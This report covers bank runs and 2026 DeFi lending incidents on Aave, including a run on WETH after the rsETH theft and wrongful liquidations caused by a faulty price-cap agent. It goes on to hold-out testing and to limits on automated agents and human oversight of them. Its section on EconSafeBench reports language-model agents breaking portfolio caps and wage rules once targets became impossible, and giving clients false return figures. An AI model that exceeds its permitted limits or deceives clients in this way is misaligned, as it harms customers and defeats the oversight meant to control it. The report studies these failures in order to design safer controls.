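Here R is the final return on each dollar invested, r is the promised early payment per dollar deposited, and f is the share of deposits that people withdraw early. The payment cannot fall below zero. The lecture notes *Bank Runs* use 100 depositors and an early payment of 1.28 dollars. If each has deposited one dollar, a completed project doubles the money, and 25 people really need theirs early, the results are:

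| Share who try to withdraw early | Payment for withdrawing | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 dollars | 1.81 dollars |
| 50% | 1.28 dollars | 1.44 dollars |
| 56.25% | 1.28 dollars | 1.28 dollars |
| 70% | 1.28 dollars | 0.69 dollars |
| 100% | 1.28 dollars for the first 78 people, almost nothing for the rest | Nothing |

A depositor who expects fewer than 56% to withdraw should wait, and one who expects more should withdraw at once. Both expectations come true if everyone shares them. If only the 25 withdraw, depositors receive 168 dollars in total. In a run they receive 100, because the bank has to stop every project.

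Diamond and Dybvig say that the change in expectations could depend on almost anything, and a shared forecasting model is one possibility. Suppose that 40 of the 75 patient depositors use agents that run the same model, which wrongly predicts the bank's failure in one month out of a hundred. When it does, 65 people withdraw, and everyone else should follow. If each agent had its own model with the same error rate and independent errors, the chance of enough of them erring in the same month to start a run would be practically zero. A model's error rate can therefore be acceptable when one customer uses the model but dangerous when thousands do.

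A bank can stop a run by suspending withdrawals after the first 25. Patient depositors then know that the remaining projects will run to completion, so they have no reason to panic. This fully solves the problem only if the bank knows how many people need their money early. When that number varies, Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can do better. Insurance also removes most of the reason for an agent to withdraw insured savings when it predicts a bank failure.

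Many lending protocols have no such insurance and make depositors wait when the money runs out. *Axient* (2026), a design for a credit protocol, warns that a withdrawal queue makes the delay explicit but does not remove the risk of a run. It simulates depositors requesting 40% of the main lenders' funds but assumes that the pool suffers no credit losses while it pays them, which leaves out one of the main reasons depositors run.

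### The Aave withdrawals of April 2026

On 18 April 2026, an attacker used a forged message between blockchains to obtain 116,500 rsETH, a token that the company Kelp DAO issues against staked ether. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), written by several of the protocol's service providers, says the attacker deposited 89,567 of these tokens on Aave and borrowed about $193 million in ether-based tokens. The oracle reported the normal exchange rate for rsETH and could not detect that part of the token's backing was gone. Unlike the pricing fault that caused wrongful liquidations in March, this was not an oracle error in the usual sense. The attacker's loans kept health factors of 1.01 to 1.03, so nobody could liquidate them.

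Depositors rushed to withdraw WETH, the tokenised form of ether that made up most of the attacker's borrowing. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026) shows that the WETH available for withdrawal on Aave's main Ethereum market fell from 689 million dollars to 1.5 million in two hours. The attacker had borrowed about 122 million of that, so other users took out most of the rest. Depositors who were too late to withdraw borrowed about 300 million dollars in stablecoins against their trapped deposits, and within 12 hours the two largest stablecoin pools were also empty.

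Aave's emergency team began to freeze rsETH at 18:52 UTC, 77 minutes after the theft. This stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it, but not withdrawals of WETH. The team later froze WETH too, at 02:28 on 19 April according to Glassnode. The incident report gives the date as 20 April, but the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026) supports Glassnode's date, since a post from later on 19 April appears below the announcement. By 02:28 the WETH pool had been empty for about seven hours, so the freeze did not cause the shortage. Glassnode argues that it made recovery harder by blocking new deposits that could have refilled the pool.

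There was a real loss to escape, so this was not purely a panic of the kind Diamond and Dybvig describe. The incident report estimated bad debt of 123.7 million dollars if Kelp spread the loss over all holders of rsETH, and 230.1 million if only holders outside the main Ethereum network bore it. WETH depositors on the main Ethereum market would lose 1.54% in the first case and nothing in the second. Those on Mantle, a smaller network, would lose 9.54% in the first case and 71.45% in the second.

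The loss also gave depositors a reason to leave before others did. In the worse case, Mantle's pool of 46,946 WETH would be short by 33,542. If depositors withdrew 10,000 WETH first, the loss for those who stayed would rise from 71% to 91%. One user made this argument in the comments on the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, and added that people with bots could withdraw the money from each new loan repayment before ordinary depositors could react.

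Depositors also seem to have feared larger losses than were likely. Another user reported in *rsETH incident* that deposits on the Arbitrum and Base networks would fetch less than half their value on an exchange. The report's worse case put losses at 27% on Arbitrum and 23% on Base. A buyer would want some discount for the delay and uncertainty, but anyone who sold at that price probably lost more than they would have by waiting. In May, Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) reported progress on a recovery effort that included liquidating positions, recovering collateral and refilling the lockbox, the reserve that backs rsETH on other networks.

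The shortage put borrowers at risk too. When a WETH pool is empty, a liquidator who seizes WETH collateral receives a claim on the pool instead of the token, which slows liquidations and makes further bad debt more likely. Aave also cut the interest rate on WETH loans to keep heavily indebted borrowers from falling further into debt. A user objected that this would make WETH even scarcer, presumably because cheaper loans give borrowers less reason to repay. The rate cut protected borrowers from insolvency but made it somewhat harder for depositors to withdraw their money.

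Two companies claim their automated tools helped customers get their money out of danger. Hypernative's *What Aave's $200M Bad Debt Problem Revealed About Institutional Risk Infrastructure* (2026) says that customers who had set up automatic withdrawals got out before the pools locked and were "first-in-line" when repayments released more money. The article gives no customer numbers or transaction records to support this. Zyfai says its agents spotted the danger early and moved funds to safer pools, but Bankless (2026) cautions that this is the company's own account.

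Even if both claims are true, they show a benefit to individual depositors but not to depositors as a group. The pool held the same amount of money however fast anyone withdrew it, so each dollar an agent withdrew was one that another depositor could not. If every depositor had had such an agent, the pool would only have emptied sooner.

An agent working for the protocol might have helped everyone by stopping new loans against rsETH within minutes. This would have reduced the loss and therefore depositors' reason to run. A user in Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026) called for autonomous agents that could halt withdrawals or block suspicious activity faster than people can. But depositors may read a sudden freeze as bad news, so a false alarm could start a run on a sound pool.

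### Cascades and shared models

Agents that protect borrowers can also affect one another through prices. In a liquidation cascade, liquidators sell the collateral they have seized, the price falls, and more loans become open to liquidation. A protective agent interrupts this process if it repays debt from savings, but can add to the price fall if it sells collateral instead. In the ether example, an agent would have to sell 2,625 dollars of collateral to restore the health factor from 1.10 to 1.33, not much less than the 3,150 dollars of ether a liquidator would receive at a health factor just below 1.

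In the calm market described earlier, about 8.5% of such loans would reach liquidation within a week. For every 100 loans, liquidators would receive about $27,000 of ether, while protective agents selling collateral for all 100 would sell $262,500. If a million borrowers used the same agent with the same threshold, the sales could therefore cause the price fall that the agent was meant to protect them from. Different thresholds would spread the sales over time, and repaying the loans from savings would avoid them.

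There is plenty of evidence that liquidations happen together. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) counts 886 Aave liquidations on the Arbitrum network alone on 10 October 2025, the day with the largest dollar volume of crypto liquidations up to then. These counts do not show how many liquidations caused others, since one fall in prices can endanger many loans at once.

The evidence on how a cascade would spread is more theoretical. *Vault as a credit instrument* models how liquidations drain the market for collateral while limits on withdrawals trap lenders, so each problem worsens the other. *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (2026) ran a stress test that simulated an extreme case for ezETH, a token similar to rsETH. Borrowers had posted 64,890 ezETH on Aave's Linea market, while the local exchange held only 149, or 0.23% as much, so liquidators would have to sell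 nearly all of it elsewhere. The test assumed that users could borrow ezETH, which Aave did not allow at the time, and that every user had borrowed as much as the rules allowed.

There is even less evidence on agents that share models. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) finds that a small set of specialised liquidators handles a disproportionate share of the Aave V3 liquidations it recorded on Ethereum. A fault in a few programs could therefore disrupt many liquidations, but the finding does not show that these programs use the same model, or any AI model.

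*AIDA* (2026), a registry of failures at AI services, provides an indirect test. If smaller liquidators depended on those services more than the leading ones did, they should lose market share during an outage. The data from Aave and Compound show no detectable shift, and across all the matched outages they rule out a loss of more than five to nine percentage points. Liquidators may rarely depend on outside AI services, or large and small ones may depend on them equally. The test also covers the bots that liquidate loans, not the agents that protect borrowers. Nobody appears to have measured how protective agents that share a model behave in a real crisis.

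Regulators treat the risk as plausible. In its non-binding consultation document *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, includes concentration among the third-party AI risks that firms should manage. An operator could reduce the risk by limiting how much its agents may sell or withdraw in an hour, but only a supervisor or a protocol can detect whether several operators are about to act at once.

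### The outcome nobody observes

Once an agent has repaid a loan, nobody can observe whether the loan would have failed otherwise. This makes the agent hard to judge and corrupts the data for the next version of its model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the cycle in which a model's predictions change the environment, the changed environment produces new data, and developers retrain the model on those data.

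Suppose 1,000 loans each have a 40% chance of liquidation, and the agent makes a repayment on all of them. Only 52 are liquidated. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk of such loans at 5.2%. Because that is below the 8% threshold, the agent stops making repayments, and 400 of the next 1,000 loans are liquidated. Retraining on those records raises the estimate to 40%, and the agent starts making repayments again. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this distortion performative bias.

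The model's error is harder to fix for the lender that cut credit lines. In its new data, 60% of those firms defaulted, which appears to confirm the faulty model. The lender left no lines open at similar firms, so it has no data that could correct the model.

Recording which accounts received an intervention is necessary but not enough. If the agent acts on every account above 8%, the records contain no accounts above 8% that went without one for comparison. A simulator like Spadea and Seneviratne's can provide part of that comparison for loans on Aave, but a bank has no comparable tool for an overdraft or a missed rent payment.

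### Leaving some accounts alone

The most reliable remedy is a randomised hold-out, in which the agent does not intervene in a small random share of the accounts it has flagged. Suppose it flags 10,000 loans with a 40% chance of liquidation and holds out 500. About 200 of these will be liquidated, enough to estimate the true risk to within about four percentage points. Comparing the held-out loans with the protected ones also gives the share of liquidations that repayments prevent. If each repayment costs 10 dollars and each liquidation causes a loss of 150, the borrowers in the hold-out group forgo about 21,000 dollars in savings, or 42 dollars each on average.

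The operator can reduce the harm from holding out accounts by choosing more of them near the break-even probability, where withholding an intervention does little harm on average. The agent might hold out one in five accounts there but only one in a hundred at high risk. To estimate the risk for the whole group, the operator then counts each held-out account near the break-even probability five times and each high-risk one a hundred times.

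A gradual rollout eventually protects every customer. The operator randomly assigns customers to start in January, March or May, and compares those who have started with those still waiting. Both groups must be compared over the same weeks, because otherwise a crash in February would look like a failure of the agent. The comparison ends when the last group joins, so the operator then needs a small permanent hold-out or a new staggered start for each version of the model to prevent the retraining problem from returning.

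Both methods assume that protecting one account does not affect another. If agents sell collateral and the price falls, the fall also hurts unprotected borrowers in the comparison group, which makes the agents look more effective than they are. Randomising whole markets would capture more of this effect, but an operator may have only a few markets to compare.

The ethical objection to a hold-out is that it leaves people exposed to a loss the operator expects and could prevent, while the benefits go mainly to future customers. A borrower who lost 150 dollars because they were randomly assigned to the hold-out would have good reason to be angry, particularly if nobody had asked for their consent.

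The best argument for using a hold-out group is that the operator does not know before a test that the intervention helps. The Mint experiment left a control group without warnings, and even the best message prevented less than a tenth of the fees. When Digit's transfers were about to overdraw customers' accounts, those customers would have been safer in a hold-out group. If the intervention is a freeze or a cut in credit, people in the hold-out group keep the money or credit they already had, so it is harder to claim that the experiment deprives them of anything.

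This reply weakens as evidence accumulates. Once tests have shown that a 10-dollar repayment prevents most liquidations at 40% risk, the operator can no longer claim not to know, and it needs another reason, such as a new version of the model, for any further hold-out at that risk level. That hold-out should be small, include only people who have agreed to take part, and leave cheap protections such as alerts in place. The operator can also compensate borrowers who lose money because of the hold-out. Paying 150 dollars to each of the 200 borrowers liquidated in the example would cost 30,000 dollars, though if the operator normally funds the repayments, it would save up to 5,000 dollars by not making 500 of them. Compensation can make up for a liquidation bonus but not for an eviction, so an operator should not randomly withhold protection that it has good reason to think would keep someone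 in their home.

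## Limits on an agent's authority, and how they fail

Operators can detect a bad agent with a hold-out group only after the agent has acted on many accounts, so they also restrict what it can do to limit the harm from a wrong forecast or faulty calculation. These restrictions work even when nobody knows which forecasts are wrong, but they can themselves fail. On 10 March 2026, a safety limit on a newly deployed Aave agent helped cause 47 wrongful liquidations.

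### The usual limits

| Limit | Error it prevents | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | An action of the wrong kind, such as new borrowing | A permitted action at the wrong time |
| Spending cap | One payment that empties the savings | Many small, needless payments |
| Rate limit | A sudden jump, or a rapid series of errors | A slow error, or a response that comes too late |
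| Expiry of permission | Action on outdated instructions | Any error before the expiry date |
| Simulation before execution | An allowed action with a harmful result | Harm that the simulation does not measure |

Aave limits what its risk agents can do. These programs adjust the protocol's settings without a governance vote on each change. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, the proposal for this system, gives each agent only the permissions its task requires. Operators can also keep an agent out of certain markets. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC-Addendum]: Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) left people to set the deposit and borrowing limits of markets below 5 million dollars, because the small steps allowed to the agent might not keep up with sharp changes there. For an agent that protects borrowers, the most useful restriction is a ban on new borrowing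 and on withdrawing collateral, since repayments and deposits alone rarely push a loan into liquidation.

A spending cap may limit each payment without limiting the total. In Chainlink Labs' sample settings, no action may use more than 5,000 dollars, but the program runs every five minutes. A faulty version that paid on every run could move 60,000 dollars in an hour if the account held that much above its 2,000-dollar reserve. A daily limit would contain this error better, but it would still protect only one customer at a time. An agent that makes a needless 1,000-dollar repayment for each of 10,000 customers can stay within every cap and still tie up 10 million dollars.

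Rate limits give people time to notice a mistake, but they also slow down correct responses. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* lets another Aave agent change how steeply interest on WETH rises when the pool is nearly empty. The proposal cut the largest permitted change on the main Ethereum market from 4 to 1.5 percentage points every eight hours. In April the WETH pool emptied within two hours, so an agent under this rule could have made only one change in that time.

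An expiry date on the agent's authority guards against changes in the account holder's life. Someone who lets an agent use their savings in January may need the same money for a house deposit by June. But the authority may expire just before a crash, leaving the account holder unprotected, so the operator needs to warn them in time to renew it.

Before executing an action, the operator can simulate it on a copy of the current system. *Provide Support for Capped Oracles for Enhanced Security*, a proposal on the forum of the lending protocol Venus, reports that developers simulated an upgrade to the protocol's price system beforehand and confirmed that asset prices would not change. An agent can likewise simulate a repayment to confirm that the health factor would rise as expected. But the simulation cannot establish whether the loan needed the repayment, because that depends on how prices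 move next.

### A cap on the price of staked ether

The agent at fault in March updated a protocol-wide setting that applied to every loan secured by a particular token. It did not forecast whether any borrower would become insolvent, but its mistake forced the sale of collateral belonging to borrowers whose loans were sound, as a bad protective agent might.

The token was wstETH, which represents staked ether, meaning ether that holders have committed to help secure the Ethereum network in return for rewards. The rewards accumulate in the token, so its exchange rate against stETH, the unwrapped form of staked ether, rises by about 0.06% to 0.08% a week. Some borrowers post wstETH as collateral, borrow WETH, use it to buy more wstETH and repeat the process to multiply their rewards. Because the prices of wstETH and WETH normally move together, a setting called E-Mode lets these borrowers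 take larger loans against the same collateral. Many of them therefore have health factors only slightly above 1.

An attacker who managed to inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist. To prevent this, Aave caps the rate with a component called the Correlated Asset Price Oracle, or CAPO. An oracle supplies prices to a blockchain protocol, and this one calculates:

highest accepted rate = reference ratio + growth allowance per second × seconds since the reference time

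Aave calculates a cap on the exchange rate from a reference ratio, the time of that reference, and an allowance for growth since then. If the market rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead. The reference ratio should be the true exchange rate at the reference time. The allowance is more generous than normal growth, so if nobody updates the reference ratio and time, the cap drifts further above the market rate and leaves more room for manipulation. Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, built an agent to keep both values current. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* put that agent in charge of the caps for 14 tokens.

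### The update of 10 March

The agent made its first update at 11:46 UTC, about two hours after governance's authorisation took effect, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report that survives in a third-party copy. *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' own account, gives the figures behind the failure:

| Quantity | wstETH/stETH rate |
|---|---|
| Reference ratio before the update | 1.1572 |
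| Ratio the agent was meant to store | 1.2282 |
| Highest ratio the contract allowed | 1.1919 |
| Cap calculated after the update | 1.1939 |
| Market rate | About 1.229 |

The agent was meant to store the exchange rate from seven days earlier as the reference ratio. A rule in the contract allowed this ratio to rise by at most 3% every three days, which would stop anyone who gained control of the agent from raising the cap sharply. But the stored ratio was more than a year old and needed to rise by 6.1% to be up to date, so it rose by only 3%, to 1.1919.

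The contract did not restrict the reference time in the same way. The agent set it to seven days earlier, as if the full update had gone through. The formula then added seven days of growth, about 0.002, to a ratio that was far too low. The resulting cap of 1.1939 was about 2.85% below the market rate, and Aave began to value wstETH at the cap.

The borrowers' debts were in WETH, whose price had not changed, so their health factors fell by the same 2.85%. A loan became open to liquidation if

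health factor × (1 − 0.0285) < 1

which means any health factor below 1.029. (The *Post-Mortem* puts the line at 1.0288.) A loan at 1.02 fell to 0.99, while one at 1.05 fell to 1.02 and remained safe.

High leverage made this small error expensive. Suppose a borrower had wstETH worth 100 ether, a debt of 93 ether and a liquidation threshold of 95%. The error would lower the health factor from 1.02 to 0.99 even though the market had not moved, and a liquidator could then repay half the debt, 46.5 ether. With the 1% bonus for E-Mode loans, the liquidator would receive wstETH worth 47 ether at Aave's price but 48.3 ether at the market price. The borrower would lose 1.8 ether, about a quarter of their 7-ether stake.

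LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations in about two minutes, 20 on Aave's main Ethereum market and 27 on Prime, a separate market that used the same wstETH price feed. It noticed them within minutes, too late to prevent most of them. Chaos Labs paused the agent's updates at 13:13, and the price returned to normal at 15:54, more than four hours after the error.

### Counting the loss

The sources agree on the main facts. The *Post-Mortem* reports that liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, some of which they must have liquidated more than once. It puts the liquidators' gain at about 499 ETH, with 382 from buying wstETH below its market price and 116 from bonuses. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), the proposal to repay the borrowers, puts their loss at about 512 ETH. The difference is close to the 13 ETH that Aave collected in liquidation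 fees, which the borrowers lost but the liquidators did not keep.

LlamaRisk's report estimates the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million, an average of about $30,000 per account. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* values the liquidators' gain at $875,000, but 500 ETH was worth $1.03 million at the price Aave's oracle reported just before the error.

Estimates of the total liquidated also vary. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) gives about 26 million dollars, Protos almost 27 million, and Rekt's *Aave*, by an anonymous author, 27.78 million. Much of the difference is probably due to what each source counted. Liquidators repaid 26.6 million dollars of debt, and the wstETH they took was worth 26.9 million at Aave's mistaken price and 27.7 million at the price just before the update.

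### A rare case or a missing check

Chaos Labs replied to its critics in the thread under its *Post-Mortem*. The company accepted responsibility as the operator of the oracle, but described the fault as a narrow edge case. It said that an agent that updated the ratio regularly would never need to raise it by anywhere near 3% at once, because the wstETH rate rises by less than 0.1% a week, and that the price cap had worked for about two years without a false alarm. Its founder, Omer Goldberg, told users that its oracles had sent more than 1,200 earlier updates without an incident, according to Protos.

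LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a response in the same thread, argues that the 3% rule was a known and fixed property of the contract that the agent's software should have allowed for. The same inputs would also have produced the fault every time. If Chaos Labs had first run the update on a copy of the live blockchain, it would have found that the new cap was already holding the price down. Even without a copy, it could have compared 1.1939 with the current exchange rate.

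LlamaRisk has the stronger case. Outdated reference values were one of the reasons for introducing the agent, so finding one was foreseeable. The agent's first update was also the one most likely to need a large jump. Earlier updates are weak evidence about a new agent in that situation, and even 1,200 updates without an incident would be compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 400. Chaos Labs also changed its position. It originally denied any flaw in the underlying design, but conceded in its reply that storing a rate-limited ratio together with a timestamp was "suboptimal" and could lead to incorrect settings.

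LlamaRisk had a stake in its criticism, since it used the incident to ask for the power to co-sign such updates. It had also missed the problem. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a comment posted before the incident, supported automating the reference values and acknowledged that the method was designed to be safe. LlamaRisk says it could not inspect the agent's off-chain code, but the public *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* listed limits on the ratio and the growth rate and none on the reference time. Two security firms had also audited the agent framework, but the audits did not prevent a harmful combination of settings.

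After the incident, LlamaRisk proposed that before governance approves an agent, an independent reviewer should work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allow. This is also a good test for protective agents, and it doesn't require access to their code. If a borrower's agent must leave $2,000 in savings but has no daily spending limit, at worst it could put everything above $2,000 into a loan that was never in danger. Borrowers can judge whether they could accept that result, even if they can't evaluate the forecasting model.

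### When a limit changes an action

A limit can block a forbidden action entirely or allow a reduced version of it. According to Rekt, the agent's software looked up the highest permitted ratio and submitted that. This caused harm because it reduced the ratio but left a linked value unchanged. If the contract had instead rejected the whole update, the old cap would have stayed in place, and no loan would have failed as a result. Without any limit, the agent would have stored a ratio of 1.2282 and produced a cap of about 1.230, just above the market rate.

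A protective agent can fail in the same way when it takes two linked steps. In the ether loan described earlier, with the health factor at 1.10, an agent might repay 2,625 dollars of debt and withdraw the same value of ether to cover the cost, which would raise the health factor to 1.33. If a spending cap reduces the repayment to 1,500 dollars but the withdrawal goes ahead in full, the borrower has 5,625 dollars of ether and 4,500 dollars of debt, and the health factor falls to 1.00. Linked steps should either both go ahead in full or not happen at all.

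Chaos Labs instead chose to have the software adjust the reference time when the limit prevents the ratio from reaching its target, so that the two values together still give roughly the intended cap. On the rounded figures above, the reference time would have been about 19 weeks in the past instead of one. The company also said it was adding a check to stop any update from setting the cap below the current exchange rate plus a margin for expected growth. That check would have stopped the March update, but it belongs to the same off-chain process that LlamaRisk says outsiders cannot inspect.

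Forum users asked for a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the price. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must sometimes be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price. This objection is valid for a breaker that monitors the price continuously, but weaker for a check made only when the agent changes the cap. If someone were manipulating the rate at that moment, the check would at worst leave the old cap in place.

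A delay would also have helped. Rekt reports that the update took effect one block after the agent submitted it, with no human review. Because the exchange rate rises by only about 0.01% a day, waiting a day would have done almost no harm, and it would have let anyone compare the proposed cap with the market. An agent that repays loans during a crash cannot wait that long, so it depends more on automatic checks.

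Rekt also repeats an unconfirmed claim that the software had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the agent was connected to Aave. If this is true, Chaos Labs could have found the fault by comparing the agent's proposed caps with market rates during that month.

Limits on sudden changes are still worth keeping. In February, according to Protos, an update co-written by an AI tool led the lending protocol Moonwell to price a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, which left it with $1.8 million of bad debt. A limit that rejected any change of more than a few per cent in one update would have prevented the error.

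### Language models given a limit and a target

The software in the Aave incident followed fixed rules. A language model chooses its actions more freely, and an operator may try to restrict it just by writing rules into its instructions. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested how often eight models break economic rules while pursuing a goal. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 invented cases in five settings: managing portfolios, quoting market prices, giving financial advice and credit, setting wages, and setting prices on an online platform.

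The models act through software tools, for example by placing a trade or setting a wage. In one hiring case, a company wants to pay new staff 2,180 yuan a month, although the legal minimum is 2,320. A program checks the wage the model enters and records a violation if it is too low. Another language model judges some kinds of deception and discrimination, which can't be detected from a number alone. The tools do not block forbidden actions, so the benchmark measures whether a model obeys the limits on its own.

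Ling and colleagues test models on the same rule under three kinds of pressure: a performance target alone, a direct request from the user to break the rule, or a push to break it from another person, such as a manager or client. Across all cases, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model.

The portfolio cases include a cap on how much of a fund the model may hold in one risky asset, for example 20%. The results show how often each model's trades exceeded it:

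| Model | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Another person pushes for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 0% | 81% |

Two models broke the cap in more than 90% of cases when they had only a return target, but no model broke it when the user asked them to exceed it. An operator that tested its agent only with improper requests would have concluded that all eight models were safe. A request to exceed the cap may draw the model's attention to it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

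The result is striking, but judging by the size of the portfolio setting, each column covers only about 16 cases, which Ling and colleagues ran three times per model. Other rules produced the opposite pattern. When a user asked for a wage below the legal minimum, the models set one in 44% to 100% of their actions, compared with 0% to 25% when they had only a cost target. Operators therefore need to test how an agent responds to both user requests and targets.

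These percentages leave out cases in which the model took no action. GLM-5 set an illegal wage when asked in 57% of the actions it took, but it took no action in 71% of the cases where it was asked, so it broke the rule in about 17% of them. The operator of a protective agent would need to count missed actions as well as violations.

### When the target rises

Most of the benchmark consists of single decisions, but Ling and colleagues also ran the portfolio and wage settings for 30 rounds. Each model had a memory of earlier rounds, and its target became harder after every ten rounds. The models broke neither rule in matched control runs, where the target stayed the same.

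In the portfolio runs, every model stayed within the cap for the first ten rounds. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve. In rounds 11 to 20, seven of the eight models exceeded the cap in 90% to 100% of their actions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 20%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had almost never exceeded the cap in single decisions, did so in 100% and 90% of their actions in these rounds, respectively.

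The models' results were more evenly split on wages. In the last ten rounds the cost target was 2,200 yuan, which was impossible to meet while paying a legal wage. GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never went below the minimum wage, while the other five models did so in 47% to 100% of their actions.

Because the control runs differed only in their targets, they are good evidence that the harder targets caused the violations. The violations began when the target became impossible to meet legally, so the runs do not show that models gradually become less careful. A bank could create the same conflict by telling an agent to prevent all missed payments while keeping 2,000 dollars in each customer's savings. The agent might manage both in an ordinary month, but in a recession some customers could avoid a missed payment only if the agent spent their reserve. Even a long record of obedience would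 be little help in predicting what the agent would do then.

Ordinary code would have prevented the portfolio violations, because a trading system can reject any order that takes a holding above 20%. Chainlink Labs' template applies the same kind of check to spending. Such a check still has to cover every value that matters, including ones like the reference time, which the limit on Aave did not cover.

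### Advice and credit

The advice and credit setting is closest to the work of an agent dealing with people in financial difficulty. It includes a rule against recommending products riskier than the client has agreed to accept. Seven of the eight models never broke this rule when they had only a sales target or when the user asked them to break it. Under pressure from another person, four of the seven broke it in 6% to 21% of their actions. The eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, broke it in 19% of its actions with only a target, and in more than 80% when either the user or another person pressured it.

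The models were much less reliable about telling the truth. In one type of case, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the model must either match that figure or give the product's actual record. When no one asked them to deceive, the models gave false information in 31% to 71% of their actions. When the user asked for a false figure, six models never supplied one, and the other two did so in 2% and 12% of their actions.

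A misreported forecast is harder to restrict than an oversized trade. If an agent tells a borrower that the chance of liquidation is 40% when its model calculated 4%, the borrower may approve a repayment because of it, and a spending cap cannot detect the false figure. The operator can reduce this risk by having ordinary code insert the forecast into the message, so that the language model cannot change the number.

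Limits on which data a model may use are also hard to enforce. In some cases the model was allowed to use a client's income and risk tolerance but not their transaction history. GLM-5, which had the lowest violation rate overall, still used the forbidden data in 56% of its actions when the user asked it to. An agent that predicts missed payments may need transaction history, but the operator can withhold it from the part that recommends products so that this part cannot misuse it.

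### Invented accounts and newer models

Tests with invented accounts can show that a model is capable of breaking a rule, but not how often it would do so with real customers. Ling and colleagues designed their cases to create conflicts between a goal and a rule. If such conflicts arise in 1% of real decisions, a model that breaks the rule in 30% of them, and never otherwise, would break it in 0.3% of all decisions. The invented clients also lose no money, do not complain and cannot withdraw their permission. None of the cases involves acting on a forecast that a particular person will become insolvent, so the benchmark provides no estimate of mistaken interventions.

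The results also date quickly, and Ling and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026. They used Claude models to write cases and judge some answers, but did not test any. Newer models may do better, since two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, had the lowest overall violation rates. But both broke the portfolio cap in nearly every action once they could no longer reach the target. An operator should therefore repeat the 30-round test on any newer model before relying on it to obey a limit that code does not enforce.

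## What human oversight can and cannot do

Code can reject a trade that breaks a cap, but it can't detect that a customer is about to use their savings for a house deposit, so operators usually rely on people for judgements like that. A person can approve each action before the agent carries it out, watch the agent at work and stop it if something looks wrong, or review its actions afterwards. The right choice depends mostly on how soon the loss will occur and how easily someone can undo the action.

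### Before, during and after the action

Only approval in advance can prevent a mistake on a single account, but it makes every account wait. In the draft guidance it published in June 2026, the FSB suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, for example when an insurer decides a health claim. A loan close to liquidation is often the opposite case. Belenko and Vosorov's formula gives the chance that a loan with a health factor of 1.02 reaches liquidation while it waits for someone to decide:

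| Wait for approval | At 80% volatility | At 200% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Almost zero | 0.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 19% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 51% |
| 8 hours | 41% | 74% |

The last column represents a crash. Prices also jump in a crash, and the formula does not include jumps, so short waits are probably more dangerous than they appear in the table.

Someone who monitors an agent watches totals, such as the number of repayments in the past hour, and stops the agent if they look wrong. How much harm the agent does first depends on its speed:

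accounts affected = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If a monitor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and five to stop the agent, an agent that freezes 100 accounts a minute will have frozen 1,500. A limit of ten freezes a minute would reduce that to 150. Monitoring is therefore of little use without a rate limit. In the March incident on Aave, the 47 wrongful liquidations took about two minutes, too little time for anyone to react.

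Stopping an agent can also do harm. The FSB's draft describes a "kill switch" that may shut a system down completely or return it to human operation in stages. In a crash, a complete shutdown would leave every loan unprotected, while returning the system to human operation would leave a handful of people with thousands of cases. A lending agent could instead fall back on a fixed rule, repaying when the health factor falls to 1.10, which needs neither the faulty model nor extra staff.

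Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay them. It comes too late for the first people harmed, but it can find a fault that would otherwise recur. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen actions and find no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. At five minutes per action, the check takes just over eight hours. Reviewers can recognise a wrong balance or a payment to the wrong loan, but they can't tell whether a loan would have failed without the repayment.

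A random sample will also miss most of the customers the agent has harmed, so they need a way to request a review themselves. The FSB's draft calls this contestability and gives the example of a customer who appeals against a refused loan.

Time and reversibility together suggest a different arrangement for each kind of action:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss expected within minutes | Top-up from savings: act within limits the holder has set, then review a sample | Sale of collateral: act only if the holder agreed to a sale in advance, with a rate limit and a monitor |
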